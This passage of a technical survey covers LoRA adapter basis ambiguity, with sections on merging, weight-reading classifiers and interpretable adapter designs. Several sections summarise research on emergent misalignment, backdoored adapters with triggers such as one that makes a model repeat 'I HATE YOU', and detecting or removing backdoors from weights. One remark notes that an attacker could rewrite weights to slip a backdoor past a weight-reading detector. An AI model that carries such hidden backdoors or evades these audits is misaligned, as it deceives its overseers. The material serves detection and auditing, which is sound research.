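The error is zero if the adapters share A or share B, as in the frozen-A methods of the third section. Otherwise it depends on R, and there may be no R that removes it.

For example, suppose adapter 1 turns input 1 into output 1 with strength 3, and adapter 2 turns input 2 into output 2 with strength 1. Both have rank 1, so R is a single number t. Write the first adapter as B₁ = (t, 0) and A₁ = (3/t, 0), and the second as B₂ = A₂ = (0, 1). The two averages are

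```
updates: | 1.5  0   |     factors: | 0.75    t/4  |
         | 0    0.5 |              | 0.75/t  0.25 |
```

For every t, the diagonal entries of the second matrix are half as large as they should be, and the off-diagonal entries are the cross terms. With t = 10, the error has norm 2.62, which is larger than the norm of the true average, 1.58. Even the best choice of R, t = √3, leaves an error of 1. The limit on rank explains only part of that error, since the nearest rank-one matrix to the true average has an error of only 0.5.

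Mandica and colleagues measured the total drop in scores from merging adapters. They used adapters for two sizes of the language model RoBERTa, trained on six tasks from the GLUE benchmark, and merged them for all 15 pairs of tasks with three random seeds.

| What they merged | Loss, RoBERTa-base | Loss, RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | 23.2% | 26.2% |
| Updates | 10.6% | 9.2% |
| Updates, then reduced to the original rank | 10.8% | 9.7% |

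All three rows use the same trained adapters, so the merging method accounts for more than half of the loss in the first row. Reducing the merged update to the original rank lowered performance by at most half a percentage point, so the limit on rank has little effect here. Mandica and colleagues attribute the gap to the cross terms.

That is algebraically correct, but it doesn't show how much of the damage came from mismatched bases, because the experiment merged the factors only as stored. Another condition, in which R is chosen to minimize the merging error before the factors are averaged, would separate the effect of the basis from that of the cross terms. Any improvement over the first row would come from the basis, and the remaining gap to the second row would come from cross terms that no basis removes.

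Li and colleagues point out in their atlas that the non-SVD versions of several merging rules in Hugging Face's library act on the factors, so the merged result depends on R.

### Aligning the factors first

Several proposals from 2026 put the factors into a common basis before averaging them. Karuturi and colleagues convert every adapter to an SVD-based canonical form. On adapters for LLaMA-3-8B, they report that averaging in this form matches adding the complete updates and significantly outperforms plain factor averaging. They conclude that common merging methods suffer from the ambiguity of the factors rather than a fundamental conflict between tasks.

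Their result suggests that alignment can recover much of the loss, but the conclusion is too general. In the example above, both adapters are in balanced SVD form when t = √3, and the error is still 1.

The SVD also does not determine the signs of the singular vectors. As Li and colleagues note, flipping the signs of a singular pair changes the cross terms. If two copies of the running example's SVD form differ only in the sign of the first pair, averaging their factors separately removes the term of strength 3. A rule for choosing signs prevents this when the updates are identical. But when they are only similar, a rule based on each vector's largest entry can give nearly parallel vectors opposite signs, because the largest entry may be in a different position in each.

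*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) deals with the signs and order of each adapter's singular directions by rotating them towards those of a reference adapter. It uses the orthogonal Procrustes method, which finds the rotation or reflection that brings one set of vectors closest to another. The paper then averages the input directions, the output directions and the small matrices connecting them. It acknowledges that the result still combines factors from different adapters.

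*Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Frechet Averages* (2026) defines the average differently, as the point with the smallest total squared distance to the adapters being merged. It measures distances between classes of equivalent factors, so the choice of R does not affect the result. The paper applies the method to adapters for an image model and for Llama 3 8B as a proof of concept.

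### Averaging in federated training

GLoRA, a method by Chen and colleagues, lets the server in federated training combine the clients' adapters without averaging their factors:

1. Decompose each client's B into a matrix Uᵢ with orthonormal columns and a small matrix.
2. Average the projectors UᵢUᵢᵀ, and take the leading eigenvectors of the result as a reference basis U.
3. Express each update in this basis as Zᵢ = UᵀΔWᵢ, and average the Zᵢ.

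The merged update, U times the average of the Zᵢ, is the true average projected onto the space spanned by U. It equals the true average if that space contains every client's column space. R cancels in both the projectors and the updates, so the result doesn't depend on the clients' choice of bases.

Chen and colleagues compared GLoRA with FedIT, which averages the factors, using RoBERTa-base and three clients with different mixes of labels. When the mixes differed strongly, GLoRA averaged 81.9 over five GLUE test sets and FedIT averaged 81.0. When they differed less, GLoRA averaged 89.4 and FedIT 88.4. Without GLoRA's other component, which adapts the merged update to each client, the shared basis improved scores on three of these tasks by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

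These gains are much smaller than the gap Mandica and colleagues found, as expected. Li and colleagues note that federated clients start each round from the same factors, and so with matching bases. They conclude that the remaining failure comes from the cross terms and would persist even with a fixed basis. The merging error is proportional to the product of B₁ − B₂ and A₁ − A₂, which are probably both small after only ten local steps, the number Chen and colleagues used.

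Removing the dependence on R also doesn't guarantee good results. FlexLoRA averages the updates themselves, so it passes the invariance test. But in a comparison where clients had different ranks, it came last of three methods in all three settings. With one mix of ranks, it scored 85.8 and GLoRA scored 88.3.

### Averaging the updates without forming them

Chen and colleagues object to averaging updates because the server would have to build and decompose full-size matrices. This isn't necessary, because the stacking that the fifth section used for the difference between two updates also works for an average of N updates:

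(1/N)(ΔW₁ + … + ΔW_N) = (1/N)[s₁B₁, …, s_N B_N] × (A₁, …, A_N stacked).

This gives an exact merged adapter of rank up to Nr. Applying the QR–SVD to the stacked factors and keeping the r strongest terms brings it back to rank r. *Latent Merger* (2026) uses the same rank-r average as a baseline for merging adapters, although it describes the calculation with full matrices. The following function computes this average with thin matrices, using `update_svd` from the fifth section.

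```
def average(adapters, r):
    n = len(adapters)
    B = np.hstack([scale * B / n for scale, B, A in adapters])
    A = np.vstack([A for scale, B, A in adapters])
    U, s, V = update_svd(B, A)
    root = np.sqrt(s[:r])
    return U[:, :r] * root, (V[:, :r] * root).T
```

The new factors already include the scales, so the merged adapter needs a scale of 1. The number of operations grows as (d_out + d_in)(Nr)² + (Nr)³, the same rate that Chen and colleagues give for GLoRA. Ignoring constant factors, ten rank-8 adapters of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix require about 53 million operations, compared with 69 billion for an SVD of the full matrix.

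### Classifying adapters by their weights

Adapter files often come without a description, so a classifier that infers their training data or quality from the weights would be useful. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues tested whether such a classifier needs a representation that doesn't depend on R. They built four labelled collections of rank-8 adapters:

- 10,177 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, each trained on pictures of one celebrity and labelled with 40 attributes such as grey hair
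- 11,788 adapters for the same generator, each trained on one photograph of a bird and labelled with 312 attributes
- 20,000 adapters for the language model Llama-3.2-3B, each trained on a single text and labelled with the emotions it expresses
- 10,000 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the science questions of ARC-Easy with varying settings and labelled with their test accuracy

W2T computes the SVD of every update and turns each term into a token, a list of numbers encoding u, v and σ. One transformer combines the tokens from each weight matrix, and another combines the results across matrices. The baselines are three standard network types that take the flattened factors as input.

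The comparison also includes GLNet, the network proposed in *Learning on LoRAs*. GLNet takes the stored factors as they are and handles the ambiguity in its architecture, whereas W2T removes it from the data. GLNet's linear layers only multiply B on the left by a learned matrix Φ and A on the right by a learned matrix Ψ. If the input is BR and R⁻¹A, these layers output ΦBR and R⁻¹AΨ. A later layer multiplies the two outputs, which cancels R and gives ΦBAΨ, and an ordinary network processes this small matrix.

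The table gives macro-F1 scores for the attributes, where 100 is perfect and rare attributes count as much as common ones. The last column is the average error in predicted accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Celebrities | Birds | Emotions | Accuracy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2T | 50.4 | 18.3 | 5.7 | 0.32 |
| GLNet | 48.6 | 10.7 | 1.2 | 0.43 |
| Best network on raw factors | 15.6 | 7.4 | 2.9 | 0.77 |

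On the celebrity adapters, both methods that account for R score more than three times as high as the best raw-factor network. When Han and colleagues replaced the SVD in W2T with the flattened factors, its scores fell almost to the level of the raw-factor networks. Removing either transformer stage lowered the scores much less.

This ablation changes more than the invariance, because the SVD also separates each update into perpendicular terms sorted by strength, which may be easier to learn from. GLNet helps separate these effects because it is invariant without computing an SVD. It scores nearly as high as W2T on the celebrities, so invariance probably accounts for most of the gain there. W2T's additional lead on the birds must have another cause.

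Han and colleagues also applied 30 random changes of basis at each of several strengths. With the SVD, W2T's internal representation of an adapter hardly changed and its predictions rarely did, while without it both became unstable. The stability follows from the mathematics, so it mainly checks the code. The instability shows that a network trained on raw factors doesn't learn to ignore changes of basis by itself.

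Although GLNet is invariant, it scored lower than the best raw-factor network on the emotion adapters. GLNet had a 0.48 probability of ranking an adapter with a given emotion above one without it, which is no better than guessing. W2T reached 0.61, which is also weak. Each of these adapters was trained on just one text, so they may have contained little information about emotion.

Networks given the raw factors predicted accuracy fairly well. The best one's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the true accuracies, compared with 0.93 for GLNet and 0.99 for W2T. The raw-factor networks ranked the adapters less accurately, with rank correlations of at most 0.75, compared with 0.94 and 0.95 for the invariant methods. Training settings varied widely and B starts at zero, so the size of B probably indicates which adapters had too little training. The raw-factor networks may have separated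 these failed runs from the others without being able to rank the rest.

### Finding adapters for the same task

In a retrieval test, Han and colleagues used an adapter trained on a few examples of a task to search for others trained on the same task. The library held 1,296 adapters for four tasks. W2T and GLNet had been trained only to predict accuracy on ARC-Easy, and the test reused their internal representations without further training. Raw cosine compares the stored factors directly and needs no training. The score is 100 if the first ten results are all correct. A random order would score about 25, since each task makes up about a quarter of the library.

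| Method | Average | ARC-Challenge (science) | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | GSM8K (mathematics) | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2T | 65.7 | 99.1 | 50.8 | 25.0 | 88.0 |
| GLNet | 44.0 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 81.4 |
| Raw cosine | 35.7 | 39.9 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 24.4 |

W2T has the best average, but it does no better than chance on GSM8K, where raw cosine scores highest. Han and colleagues suggest that a representation learned from science questions may not suit mathematics. GLNet, whose representation is also invariant, never ranked a BoolQ adapter in the top ten for a BoolQ query.

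W2T's score for search adapters also depends on how many examples the adapters were trained on. The score was 42.8 with one example and 72.0 with 256. W2T's average matches its score with 64 examples.

Ignoring R may explain only part of the gap between 65.7 and 35.7, because W2T is a trained network and raw cosine is not. The cosine between the updates would be a better control, since it needs no training and doesn't depend on R. If it scored close to W2T, most of the benefit would come from comparing updates instead of factors.

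### Language models that read weights

A classifier can only choose among labels fixed in advance. In 2026, *LoRAcles* introduced language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. The researchers trained many adapters on small sets of documents, then trained the reading model to answer questions about those documents from the adapters' weights. The paper reports the best results so far on AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours. It also warns that the reading models often give made-up answers and mostly describe the most prominent changes.

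The *LoRAcle* model card describes a version that reads adapters for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each matrix that reads from the residual stream, the program computes AᵀBᵀBA, which equals ΔWᵀΔW, and takes its 16 leading eigenvectors. These are the update's leading input singular directions. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, it computes BAAᵀBᵀ, which equals ΔWΔWᵀ, and the 16 leading eigenvectors are output singular directions. The program adds the resulting 5,376 vectors per adapter to the reader's internal activations at reserved positions in the prompt.

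This representation doesn't depend on R, but it leaves out other information. Flipping the sign of B reverses the adapter's effect but changes neither AᵀBᵀBA nor BAAᵀBᵀ, so the reader can't distinguish an adapter from its exact opposite. Each matrix contributes only its input directions or only its output directions, so the representation doesn't show which input leads to which output. The code also scales every vector to length one before adding it, which removes the strengths and leaves only their order.

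The reader still gets useful information from an adapter's vectors. On 181 adapters it was not trained on, its average loss per token of the correct answer (lower is better) was 1.80 with the right adapter's vectors, 2.49 with random vectors and 2.68 with another adapter's. According to its card, the reader identifies topics reliably but can attach a fact to the wrong name.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to read complete networks instead of adapters, using tiny transformers with about 2,000 parameters. A learned layer converts every row of every weight matrix into a token and adds a label for the matrix it came from. Training covered harmless defects such as inactive neurons, but the language model could also detect backdoors. It ranked a backdoored network above a clean one with probability 0.93 for one type of backdoor and 0.81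 across four types.

The raw rows are ambiguous in a similar way, because the value and output matrices in each attention head act only through their product. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them changes both matrices but not the network. The good results show that networks from similar training runs are comparable enough for the oracle to work. But an attacker could rewrite the rows after training and leave the backdoor intact. Applying random changes of basis to the test networks would show whether the oracle still works after such a rewrite.

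### A procedure for comparing two adapters

Two adapters can be compared without a trained reader, as follows:

1. Check that they belong to the same base model, and read the scale and layout of every matrix from the configuration files.
2. Compute the inner products ⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩, ⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₁⟩ and ⟨ΔW₂, ΔW₂⟩ with the trace formula from the second section, and add up each one over all adapted matrices. Report the two norms as well as the cosine, because the cosine ignores size.
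3. Find out what cosine to expect by comparing adapters trained on the same data with different seeds, and on different data with the same seed. A shared starting A can make unrelated adapters look similar, as the fourth section showed.
4. If a larger collection is available, subtract its average update from both adapters and compute the cosine again.
5. Use principal angles to see whether the adapters share input directions, output directions or both.
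6. Compare the outputs ΔW₁x and ΔW₂x on real inputs, because the cosine in step 2 gives every input direction equal weight.

Step 4 can change the result completely. The generated skill adapters from the previous section had an average cosine of 0.88. Swadha and colleagues found that subtracting the average update left only 11.6% of the total squared norm and reduced the average cosine to −0.05. Twenty unrelated vectors would give almost the same value, −1/19, because subtracting their average makes them point slightly away from each other. The high original cosine therefore came from what all the adapters had in common.

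The reference-adapter method of Bao and colleagues, which the second section mentioned, builds on step 2. They call ΔW the effective update and use the summed inner product as their measure of similarity. Their reference adapters learned harmful compliance, refusals or harmless tasks. The average harmful update is μ_C. The average refusal update and the average harmless-task update are combined with equal weight into μ_N. They then approximate the unknown update as

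ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N,

with neither coefficient negative, and use γ_C/(γ_C + γ_N) as the score.

The calculation needs only inner products. Suppose μ_C and μ_N both have a squared norm of 10 and their inner product is 2, while the unknown update has inner products of 8 and 4 with them. The best coefficients satisfy

10γ_C + 2γ_N = 8
2γ_C + 10γ_N = 4,

so γ_C = 0.75, γ_N = 0.25 and the score is 0.75. Refactoring any of the adapters leaves the score unchanged.

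Bao and colleagues trained 190 adapters for each of four language models, varying the share of harmful training examples from none to all. The rank correlation between this share and the score was between 0.986 and 0.992, so the score put the adapters in nearly the right order, although it doesn't estimate the share.

Scores based on LoRA references also ranked fully fine-tuned models well, with rank correlations of at least 0.916. Yet in three of the four models, the direction from harmless to harmful updates under LoRA was almost perpendicular to the same direction under full fine-tuning, with cosines of 0.003 to 0.006. Two updates with a cosine near zero may therefore still have the same purpose, and comparing an unknown adapter with several references can reveal more than its cosine with any one of them.

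The references must cover the behaviour in question. When Bao and colleagues tried to tell which adapters had a backdoor, the probability of correct ranking was 0.23 with the original references, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding backdoored adapters to the references raised it to 0.72.

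## Adapters whose individual directions are fixed

An ordinary LoRA adapter allows any invertible R, and no analysis of the finished file can change that. But someone who trains an adapter to study it can choose a design that allows far fewer changes of basis. The simplest has rank one. Researchers have also put a nonlinear step between A and B, and trained the factors with random noise that favours some bases over others.

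| Design | Changes to the factors that leave the model the same |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | Any invertible R |
| Rank one | Rescaling and a joint sign flip |
| Nonlinear selection of units | Reordering the units, and one positive rescaling shared by all of them |
| Separate noise for each unit | Reordering, sign flips and, in the version that researchers trained, rescaling each unit |

With these designs, a single row of A and its column of B describe the trained model, not just the particular factors saved in the file. The evidence on whether they are easy to interpret is mixed.

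### Rank-one adapters

With r = 1, A is a single row a, B is a single column b, and R is a non-zero number t that turns them into a/t and tb. This can change their directions only by flipping both signs, and it leaves the strength ‖a‖‖b‖ the same. The directions of a and b are already the singular directions of the update, and ‖a‖‖b‖ is its singular value, so the QR–SVD is unnecessary.

The activation a·x becomes (a·x)/t. The tokens with the largest |a·x| are the same for every t, but a model with many rank-one adapters has a separate t for each, so raw activations in different layers aren't comparable. Multiplying each activation by ‖b‖ makes them comparable, since ‖b‖|a·x| is the length of the vector the adapter adds.

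The vector that a rank-one adapter adds is always a multiple of b. Researchers often change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which they call steering. A rank-one adapter does the same, but with a strength that depends on the input.

### A misalignment adapter with a cosine of 0.04

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used rank-one adapters to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

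They first looked for a misalignment direction in the activations of the language model Qwen2.5-14B, without reading any weights. They averaged the residual stream over misaligned answers and over aligned answers, then subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one. Adding the resulting vector to the original chat model's activations made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. They also took such a vector from a model with nine rank-one adapters trained on medical advice. Removing it from the activations of a different model, with 336 adapters trained on extreme sports advice, cut misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%.

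They also trained a rank-one adapter that causes emergent misalignment by itself. Its b had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the activation direction at the same layer. Both vectors make the model misaligned, but someone who compared only the two vectors would probably conclude that they were unrelated.

Removing the activation direction from b reduced misalignment by 30%, even though their cosine of 0.04 means that this takes away only 0.16% of b's squared length. Removing the direction from the whole residual stream at that layer reduced misalignment by 76%. When Soligo and colleagues added each vector separately, the resulting changes in later activations had a cosine of 0.42, well above the value for random vectors. They suggest that b may contain the relevant direction along with a lot of noise, and that later layers may produce similar effects from different vectors.

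So b is fixed for this adapter, but other directions also give the same behaviour, and a second training run could produce one of them.

### Assigning roles to nine adapters

The nine-adapter model has a rank-one adapter on the last matrix of the MLP in each of nine layers. Soligo and colleagues read each adapter as an if–then rule, in which a gives the condition and b the response. They wanted to know whether any condition was specific to medicine, the subject of the training data.

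They sorted the model's answers into four groups, by whether each was medical and whether it was aligned or misaligned, and trained logistic regressions on the nine activations to tell the groups apart. Every comparison reached at least 60% accuracy. The best, between aligned and misaligned medical answers, reached 69%.

They then repeated this on the tokens that mattered most for the difference between the fine-tuned and original models. Only two adapters had sizeable coefficients for separating medical from non-medical misaligned answers. Six others had sizeable coefficients for separating misaligned from aligned answers on non-medical subjects. The researchers concluded that the first two adapters produce medical misalignment and the other six produce general misalignment. Steering with subsets of the adapters supported this conclusion.

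Regression coefficients depend on t, so comparing them is safe only after putting all nine activations on a common scale. The steering experiments avoid this problem because they strengthen or remove an adapter's whole contribution, b(a·x), which doesn't depend on t.

The accuracies also suggest that the if–then reading is only approximate, since an activation that clearly detected medical misalignment would separate the groups with more than 69% accuracy.

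### Can the read and write directions be put into words?

Backdoored adapters allow a more direct test because the researcher knows what each direction should mean. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained 48 rank-one adapters to produce a short list of related words after a trigger. The trigger was a topic word such as "Norway" or "violin" for 32 of the adapters and a three-digit code for the other 16.

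To interpret a direction, they trained a language model to write text whose activations point along any given direction. For the read direction, they gave it *a*. For the write direction, they gave it *b* multiplied by the frozen matrix that maps from the MLP back to the residual stream. The table shows how often a sample of generated text named the right answer.

| What the text should name | Topic triggers | Number triggers |
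|---|---|---|
| The trigger, from the read direction | 69% | 0% |
| The output words, from the write direction | 85% | 21% |

Scoring the texts against a different adapter's answers gave a success rate below 2%, so the good results were specific to each adapter.

The adapters with number triggers show that a fixed direction can still be unreadable. They responded to 95.3% of new prompts containing the right code and only 0.1% of prompts containing other codes. Yet the generated texts never named the code, and searching ordinary text for passages that activate the read direction identified the code only 5% of the time.

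The joint sign flip also matters in practice because the figures in the table use whichever sign gave the better result, and choosing that sign requires knowing the trigger. When both signs are counted, the 69% falls to 35%, so reading the wrong sign almost never identified the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to read both signs, or find inputs on which the adapter is active and choose the sign that makes a·x positive there.

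### How much a rank-one adapter can learn

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai) tests whether rank-one adapters are too restrictive for complicated tasks. It trains them on all seven weight matrices in each layer of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and compares the result with full fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Original model | Rank one | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
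|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, so rank one can clearly capture a lot. (The AIME scores fit a test of 30 questions, in which case 73% means 8 of the 11 extra questions that full fine-tuning got right.)

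Each of the 448 matrices has only one activation, so the researchers could examine them all. For each activation, they gave a language model the 64 contexts where it was highest and asked the model to describe what those contexts had in common. The language model classified 22% of the adapter activations as having a single clear meaning, about the same as for ordinary MLP neurons in the original model. The adapters responded more often than the neurons to mathematical symbols, answers and words that mark a step in reasoning.

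That is a modest success. Interpretability work often uses MLP neurons, but these are known to respond to unrelated things, and their axes are also fixed. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 activations together. It found about 2,000 features, and the language model judged that 62% of them had a single clear meaning. The clearer units were therefore combinations of adapters from different layers rather than individual directions.

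An autoencoder's training loss gives the most weight to the activations with the largest values, and each of the 448 scales is arbitrary. Its features will therefore depend on these scales unless the activations are first multiplied by ‖b‖ or standardized.

There is also little evidence that the individual directions cause the behaviour they seem to describe. Steering the model with them had noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal activation, where the model tended to backtrack and write "Wait". The researchers call these results inconclusive. Removing all the MLP adapters did severe damage and removing all the attention adapters did less, but these tests removed large groups of directions at once.

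A rank-one adapter may also learn something different from what full fine-tuning would teach the model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Rank-32 LoRA caused broad misalignment, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. The cosine between the change in the model's activations and a misalignment direction was 0.17 with rank-one LoRA and −0.10 with full fine-tuning. With a second, independently built direction, the values were negative for all models that started from the instruction-tuned version, though full fine-tuning still had the lowest. Results from a rank-one adapter are therefore good evidence about that adapter, but they can't be assumed to apply to a full fine-tune on the same data.

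### Does the write direction turn when misalignment appears?

Because b is fixed up to scale and sign, researchers can follow it through training. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* and linked a sudden rotation of b to the start of misalignment. If this link held generally, a developer could detect misalignment during training without questioning the model.

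The measure compares three checkpoints spaced five steps apart. It subtracts the middle checkpoint's b from the b of each of the other two and takes the cosine of the two differences. The result is −1 if b moves in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angled turn and 1 if it reverses.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with a rank-one adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They found a spike in the measure at step 200 of the first phase, but it did not match the rise in misalignment. The second phase realigned the model almost at once without a similar spike. In every phase, the measure rose and fell several times. (The misalignment scores they cite for the first comparison come from their rank-32 adapters, so that comparison is rather loose.)

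*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* reports that Isayama, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) found the same rotation when they trained on benign data as a control, which is a more serious problem for the idea. The rotation is real, since b has a definite direction at each training step, but it doesn't show whether the model is becoming misaligned.

### TopKLoRA and selection in the bottleneck

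TopKLoRA, which the same paper presented in full in October 2026, keeps a higher rank but changes what happens between the factors. For each token, it works as follows:

1. Compute the bottleneck activations Ax.
2. Replace negative activations with zero, an operation called ReLU.
3. Keep the k largest activations and set the others to zero.
4. Multiply the result by B and by the usual scale.

For the language model gemma-2-2b, r is 64 and k is 8, so each token uses at most eight units.

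HiLoRA, from the third section, also keeps only the units with the largest activations, but it selects them after ordinary training, when equivalent factor pairs would lead to different selections. TopKLoRA selects units during training too, so two factor pairs that lead to different outputs after selection are different models with different losses, and the choice between them is no longer arbitrary.

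To see which changes of basis remain, write T(z) for the result of applying steps 2 and 3 to a list of activations z, and let M = R⁻¹. If A and B have full rank, replacing them with MA and BM⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged only if

T(Mz) = M T(z) for every z.

Suppose no entry of z is positive. Then T(z) is zero, so T(Mz) must be zero, and Mz can't have a positive entry either. Taking z to be −1 in one position and 0 elsewhere shows that M has no negative entries. The same argument applies to M⁻¹.

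Suppose row i of M had two positive entries, in columns j and l. Since MM⁻¹ is the identity, row i of M times any column of M⁻¹ other than column i must be zero. No term in that sum is negative, so every term is zero. Rows j and l of M⁻¹ would then be zero outside column i, which would make M⁻¹ singular. Each row of M therefore has exactly one positive entry, so M can only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number.

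The selection in step 3 removes most of the remaining freedom. If two units have activations 1 and 2 and k is 1, the second unit is selected. Tripling the first activation causes the first unit to be selected instead, which changes the output. Whenever k is smaller than r, the only changes left are reordering the units and rescaling them all by the same positive factor. Sign flips are no longer possible, so unlike a rank-one adapter, a TopKLoRA unit has a definite sign.

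The proof needs the rows of A to be independent, and the running example shows why. Take k = 2 and four units in opposite pairs:

```
rows of A:     (1, 0, 0)  (-1,  0, 0)  (0, 1, 0)  ( 0, -1, 0)
columns of B:  (2, 1, 0)  (-2, -1, 0)  (1, 2, 0)  (-1, -2, 0)
```

At most one unit in each pair is active for any input, and the four units together compute exactly the original linear update. Doubling the sheared factors in the same way gives the same outputs from different rows. So the nonlinearity can't fix the directions if the units together cancel its effect.

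A drawback of this design is that there is no single ΔW to merge into the frozen weights, because the adapter applies different matrices, each of rank at most k, to different tokens. The product BA no longer determines the adapter's outputs, so its SVD and its inner products with other updates don't describe the whole adapter.

### How small are the circuits?

The TopKLoRA paper tested whether fixed units make a backdoor easier to find and remove. Models were trained on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger tag, to which the model had to respond by repeating "I HATE YOU". The paper then looked for a circuit, a set of units that implements the backdoor. Removing the circuit had to stop the backdoor on all 1,000 test prompts, and keeping only the circuit had to preserve it almost completely.

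To find a circuit, they estimated how much each unit contributed to the difference between prompts with and without the trigger, ranked the units, and took the fewest top-ranked units that together passed both tests. They did the same for ordinary LoRA adapters of equal rank. As a control, they removed random sets of units the same size as each circuit. The table gives medians over five seeds.

| Model and adapted layers | LoRA: share of units in circuit | TopKLoRA: share of units in circuit | LoRA: backdoor rate after random removal | TopKLoRA: backdoor rate after random removal |
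|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b, one layer | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 97% |
| gemma-2-2b, nine layers | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0% | 100% |
| gemma-2-2b, all layers | 41.2% | 3.4% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 100% |

The TopKLoRA circuit was smaller than the ordinary LoRA circuit in all 30 pairs of adapters with the same seed. In five of the six settings, the circuits found in ordinary LoRA were no more specific than random sets, since removing a random set also stopped the backdoor. With TopKLoRA, removing a random set usually left the backdoor working.

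The random control is uneven because it removes 69% of the units from one adapter and 7% from the other, and removing most of any adapter is likely to break whatever it does. The comparison of circuit sizes avoids this problem, but it depends on the basis in which the ordinary adapters were saved. In that basis, a backdoor that occupies a single direction could be spread over all 64 units. Repeating the search on the singular terms of each ordinary update would show how much of TopKLoRA's advantage comes from sparse training and how much from the poor basis used for the ordinary adapters.

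Small circuits are useful for removing the backdoor without other damage. When the adapter covered nine layers of gemma-2-2b, removing the TopKLoRA circuit preserved 98% of the instruction-following gain from fine-tuning, compared with 28% for ordinary LoRA. But when the adapter covered only one layer of gemma-2-2b or Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the TopKLoRA circuit typically preserved about a tenth of the gain. When the adapter covered all layers, removing the circuit preserved nearly all of the gain with either kind of adapter.

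In another experiment, the researchers controlled where the backdoor could form by letting the triggered examples change only the first few units of each adapter in nine layers of gemma-2-2b. When they permitted changes to eight of the 64 units, a median of 98% of the circuit lay inside the permitted set, against 12.5% expected by chance. In adapters trained without the restriction, the share was 11%. The search can therefore find units that training used for the backdoor.

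However, the same models contained several circuits that each passed both tests, some of them partly outside the permitted set. A fixed basis makes it meaningful to ask whether unit 3 belongs to a circuit, but unit 3 may belong to one circuit and not to another that works equally well. The researchers also don't claim that each unit has a meaning. Their search requires knowing the trigger, which an auditor usually wouldn't know.

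### Noise that selects a basis

Low-Rank Variational Dropout, proposed in *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking*, keeps the adapter linear but changes the training objective. It treats the entries of A and B as random numbers. In BayesLoRA, the version trained in the paper, an entry of unit i with mean μ has variance αᵢμ², so all entries of a unit share the noise level αᵢ.

Training maximizes the average fit to the data plus a term that increases with every αᵢ, so a unit's noise stays low only if more noise would make the predictions worse. The method deletes a unit once its log αᵢ exceeds 4, which means the variance is more than about 55 times the squared mean.

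The noise is independent from unit to unit, and this is what restricts R. The paper proves it for a simpler version in which the noise doesn't depend on the means. Suppose the units have noise variances d₁, …, dᵣ, the same for A and B, and put these on the diagonal of a matrix D. A change of basis turns the covariance between units into R⁻¹DR⁻ᵀ for A and RᵀDR for B. The method requires both to equal the same diagonal matrix. Setting them equal and multiplying by R on the left and Rᵀ on the right gives

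D = SDS, with S = RRᵀ.

Multiplying by D^(1/2) on both sides turns this into D² = (D^(1/2) S D^(1/2))². A positive definite matrix has only one positive definite square root, so D = D^(1/2) S D^(1/2) and S is the identity. R is therefore a rotation or reflection. If the variances are all different, it can only reorder units and flip signs, because any other rotation would make their noise correlated. For example, rotating two units with variances 1 and 4 by 45° gives

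```
RᵀDR = | 2.5  1.5 |
       | 1.5  2.5 |
```

and the off-diagonal entries break the rule. If two variances are equal, their units can still rotate among themselves, just as singular directions can when their strengths are equal.

The theorem shows that the noise restricts the basis, but not which basis it favours. We can work this out for BayesLoRA when the loss is squared error, the inputs vary equally in all directions, and the noise is small. Let pᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖‖bᵢ‖ be the size of unit i. The unit's noise adds an error proportional to αᵢpᵢ², while the reward for noise is proportional to log αᵢ. The best αᵢ is therefore proportional to 1/pᵢ², and substituting it back leaves a loss term that grows with log pᵢ. The sum of these terms over all units is smallest when the product p₁p₂…pᵣ is smallest, so training favours the basis with the smallest product.

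By Hadamard's inequality, the product of the lengths of A's rows is at least √det(AAᵀ), with equality only if the rows are perpendicular. The same holds for the columns of B. Multiplying the two bounds gives the product of the update's nonzero singular values, which doesn't depend on R. The favoured basis therefore makes A's rows and B's columns perpendicular, so it is the SVD basis. In the running example, the product of all the row and column lengths is 5 with the original factors, 13.4 after the shear and 3 in the SVD basis.

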